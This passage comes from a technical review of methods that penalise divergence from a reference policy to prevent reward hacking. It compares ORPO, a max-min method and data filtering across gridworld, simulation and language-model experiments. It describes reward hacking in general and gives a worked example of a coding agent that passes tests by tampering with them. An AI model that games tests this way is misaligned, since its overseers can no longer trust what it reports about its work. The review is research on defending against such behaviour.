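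The penalty could still prevent reward hacking on a failed seed, because a large enough λ ranks the frozen policy above the hacking one. A fourth policy might also improve on the frozen policy while staying closer to it than the oracle does. Even on a seed that passes, training might not find the oracle, since some other exploit could score higher. Opryshko and colleagues did not train any policy with the penalty.

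Their own method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, filters the training data instead. When an observed reward differs from a learned reward model's prediction, the algorithm trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both with the agent's current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. The method performed about as well as the oracle in all seven tasks (four gridworlds and three simulated robots). It needs no reference policy, but it needs initial data free of reward hacking. Without such data, it did no better than ordinary training. Training on the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. In Tomato Watering, the method also needed a model of the environment that the bucket did not affect, which ORPO does not have. A simpler baseline, which froze the reward model after the initial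 training and filtered nothing, matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks.

### Why the tomato results disagree

In the tomato gridworld of Laidlaw and colleagues, ORPO clearly improved on its reference policy. In Tomato Watering, at most 30% of seeds passed the ranking test. An important difference is that ORPO's reference had learned from the true reward in the same environment, before the researchers added some random actions. Much of the possible improvement comes from removing that randomness, so the policy can mostly do more of what the reference already does. The frozen policy learned in a different version of its environment and its skills transferred imperfectly to the full one, so the oracle may have had to move further away from it. The exploits also differ, and a competent reference would seldom go near the sprinkler.

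The two papers also measure success differently. ORPO only had to beat its reference policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose λ using the true reward. The ranking test requires the oracle to come first, so it does not allow for a policy like ORPO's best one, which outscored the policy trained on the true reward. Running both kinds of reference policy in one environment would show how much of the disagreement is due to the difference between them.

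ORPO's results are also weak evidence about an exact penalty. A policy can outscore the reference on the exact objective only if the correlation k exceeds λ/σ_proxy, which is impossible at λ = σ_proxy because no correlation exceeds 1. Yet at that weight Laidlaw and colleagues reported a true reward of 7.99, well above the reference. When Liu and colleagues ran ORPO in the same gridworld at almost the same weight, it scored 0.46, far below their reference policy's 5.96. An exact penalty should have produced neither result. Estimation or training errors seem to have helped in the first case and hurt in the second.

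### Training against the worst compatible reward

Liu and colleagues start from the fact that many true rewards are compatible with the same proxy. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, with a fixed mean and standard deviation. Their max-min method then trains the policy to maximise its return under the worst of these functions. Write g for the policy's standardised gain in proxy reward. Leaving out constants, the objective is

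maximise r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The formula comes from splitting the change in the occupancy ratio into a part proportional to the proxy reward, with squared size g², and a remainder with squared size χ² − g². Every compatible true reward, once standardised, is r times the standardised proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some function uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, that function is a negative multiple of the remainder. The last column of the earlier table shows this case for the policy that always chooses A, and the formula exactly matches the policy's loss of 0.41 standard deviations.

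ORPO penalises all of χ², whereas the max-min method penalises only the remainder. The max-min method gives its penalty more weight relative to the gain in proxy reward, √(1 − r²)/r instead of √(1 − r²), or 2.3 instead of 0.92 when r is 0.4. Both methods guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies, those with k > √(1 − r²), but the max-min method guarantees a larger one. In the three-group example, both objectives choose nearly the same policy, but the guaranteed improvement is 0.07 standard deviations under ORPO and 0.13 under the max-min method.

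The method still needs the occupancy ratio, which it learns with the same kind of discriminator as ORPO. The next table gives the worst-case returns in standard deviations of the true reward, with the reference policy at zero. ORPO* is ORPO with a more thoroughly trained discriminator.

| Environment | Assumed r | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
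| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63.3 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | Not tested | −0.10 |

Max-min policies did better than ORPO in every environment, and better than ORPO* in all but the tomato gridworld. But every score is below zero, so by this measure the reference policy was better than all of them. With exact ratios and perfect optimisation, the max-min score could not fall below zero, because the reference policy is always one of the options. The negative max-min scores therefore indicate errors in estimating the ratio or in training the policy.

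These figures also exclude pairs that the reference never visits, where the worst-case reward has no lower limit. In the tomato gridworld, the max-min policy spent 0.001% of its time in such pairs, compared with 0.003% for ORPO*. Including them would put the max-min policy ahead of ORPO* only if their reward could fall to about 13,500 standard deviations below average.

Under the true reward, the max-min policies beat the reference in all five of Liu and colleagues' environments. They also beat ORPO in the pandemic simulation (−11.01 against −12.84) and narrowly in the glucose simulation. ORPO did better in the other three, including the traffic simulation (−666 against −750), so protecting against every compatible reward meant a lower true reward in those environments.

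A linear version of the method narrows the set of possible rewards to weighted sums, with no negative weights, of features the designer lists, such as speed, acceleration and distance between cars. When the worst case could use only the proxy's features, this version achieved the only worst-case scores above zero, 0.20 in the traffic simulation and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. When Liu and colleagues used the true reward's features instead, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

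### Choosing the weight without the true reward

If the divergence were exact, setting λ = σ_proxy would be safe for every r, but it would leave no reason to depart from the reference policy. A designer who wants to improve on the reference policy therefore has to assume something about r.

Liu and colleagues trained a max-min policy for each of nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and aimed to keep the one with the best worst-case return. Unlike the selection of λ for ORPO, this rule does not use the true reward. In the glucose simulation, it selected r = 0.9, which gave a true reward of −48.2 thousand, compared with −33.3 thousand for r = 0.8. In the tomato gridworld, they used r = 0.4 even though r = 0.2 had a better worst-case return (−0.72 against −1.37). The policy trained with r = 0.4 had the highest true reward of the nine and spent far less time in unseen pairs. Worst-case returns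 for different values of r are also not directly comparable, because the set of compatible rewards changes with r.

The next table shows how many of the nine values gave a higher true reward than the reference policy. For ORPO, Liu and colleagues converted each r into the recommended λ.

| Environment | ORPO | Max-min | Values of r that worked for max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 7 | 2 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
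| Pandemic | 2 | 3 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Glucose | 6 | 3 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Tomato | 0 | 5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

No single value of r worked for max-min in all four environments. Based on the traffic and tomato results, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate r when nothing is known about r. But in the pandemic simulation, r = 0.4 gave −19.21, far below the reference policy's −12.01. Small values of r should in theory produce the most cautious policies, yet r = 0.1 gave results well below the reference in every environment, which again suggests estimation or training errors.

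They also propose estimating r from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour labelled with the true reward. Fisher's z-transformation then gives a confidence interval for r, and a cautious designer would use its lower end. This can still badly overestimate r when exploits are rare. In the three-group example, the proxy and true rewards agree exactly outside the exploits, so the 37% of 100-pair samples that contain no exploits would give a correlation of 1 and a recommended penalty weight of zero.

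Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward model's average squared error over the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. The same problem with rare exploits applies, because a small sample can miss the largest errors.

Liu and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, a method that avoids choosing a single r. For each possible r, it compares a policy's worst-case return with the best achievable for that r. It then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

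### What a capable reference makes possible

The main advantage of an occupancy penalty is that the designer does not need to know the form of the true reward. Theorem 5.1 applies to every true reward with the assumed correlation, including those that depend on features nobody listed. The general max-min method shares this advantage, but its linear version does not. If the reference policy is already close to optimal, any policy with a bound above zero is at least as close to optimal.

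The penalty can also allow a large improvement if the reference policy sometimes succeeds in the intended way. Suppose the reference policy is a coding agent that passes a task's tests in 1% of attempts, and a tenth of those passes come from tampering with the tests. Each attempt counts as one action. The proxy reward is 1 for passing, and the true reward is 1 for passing without tampering, so r is about 0.95 and the recommended λ is about 0.032.

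| Policy | χ² | Proxy reward minus exact penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Always passes, a tenth by tampering | 99 | 0.686 | 0.900 |
| Always passes by tampering | 999 | 0.001 | 0 |

Under the exact penalty, honest success can rise a hundredfold, and a policy that only tampers scores below the reference policy. However, the penalty cannot reduce the share of successes that come from tampering, because any change in that share increases χ² without raising the proxy reward. If the reference policy had never passed honestly, there would have been no honest successes for the penalty to preserve.

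### Agents that use tools

The language-model experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues cover only single responses, so neither tests how an occupancy penalty would work for agents that use tools.

Even if the divergence were exact, the penalty's effect would depend on what the designer counts as the state. If the state is the full transcript, harmless differences in wording add up. An average KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, whereas raising the probability of one dangerous tool call from 0.1% to 50% would add only about 2.8 nats. A penalty strong enough to discourage the tool call could therefore prevent almost any change in how the agent writes.

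If the state records only the condition of the agent's files and accounts, wording matters only if it changes them. If the dangerous call visibly changes them, the occupancy ratio for that outcome is 500, and this difference alone gives a χ² of about 249. But the designer must decide which parts of the environment to record, and even an exact penalty would miss harm done anywhere else.
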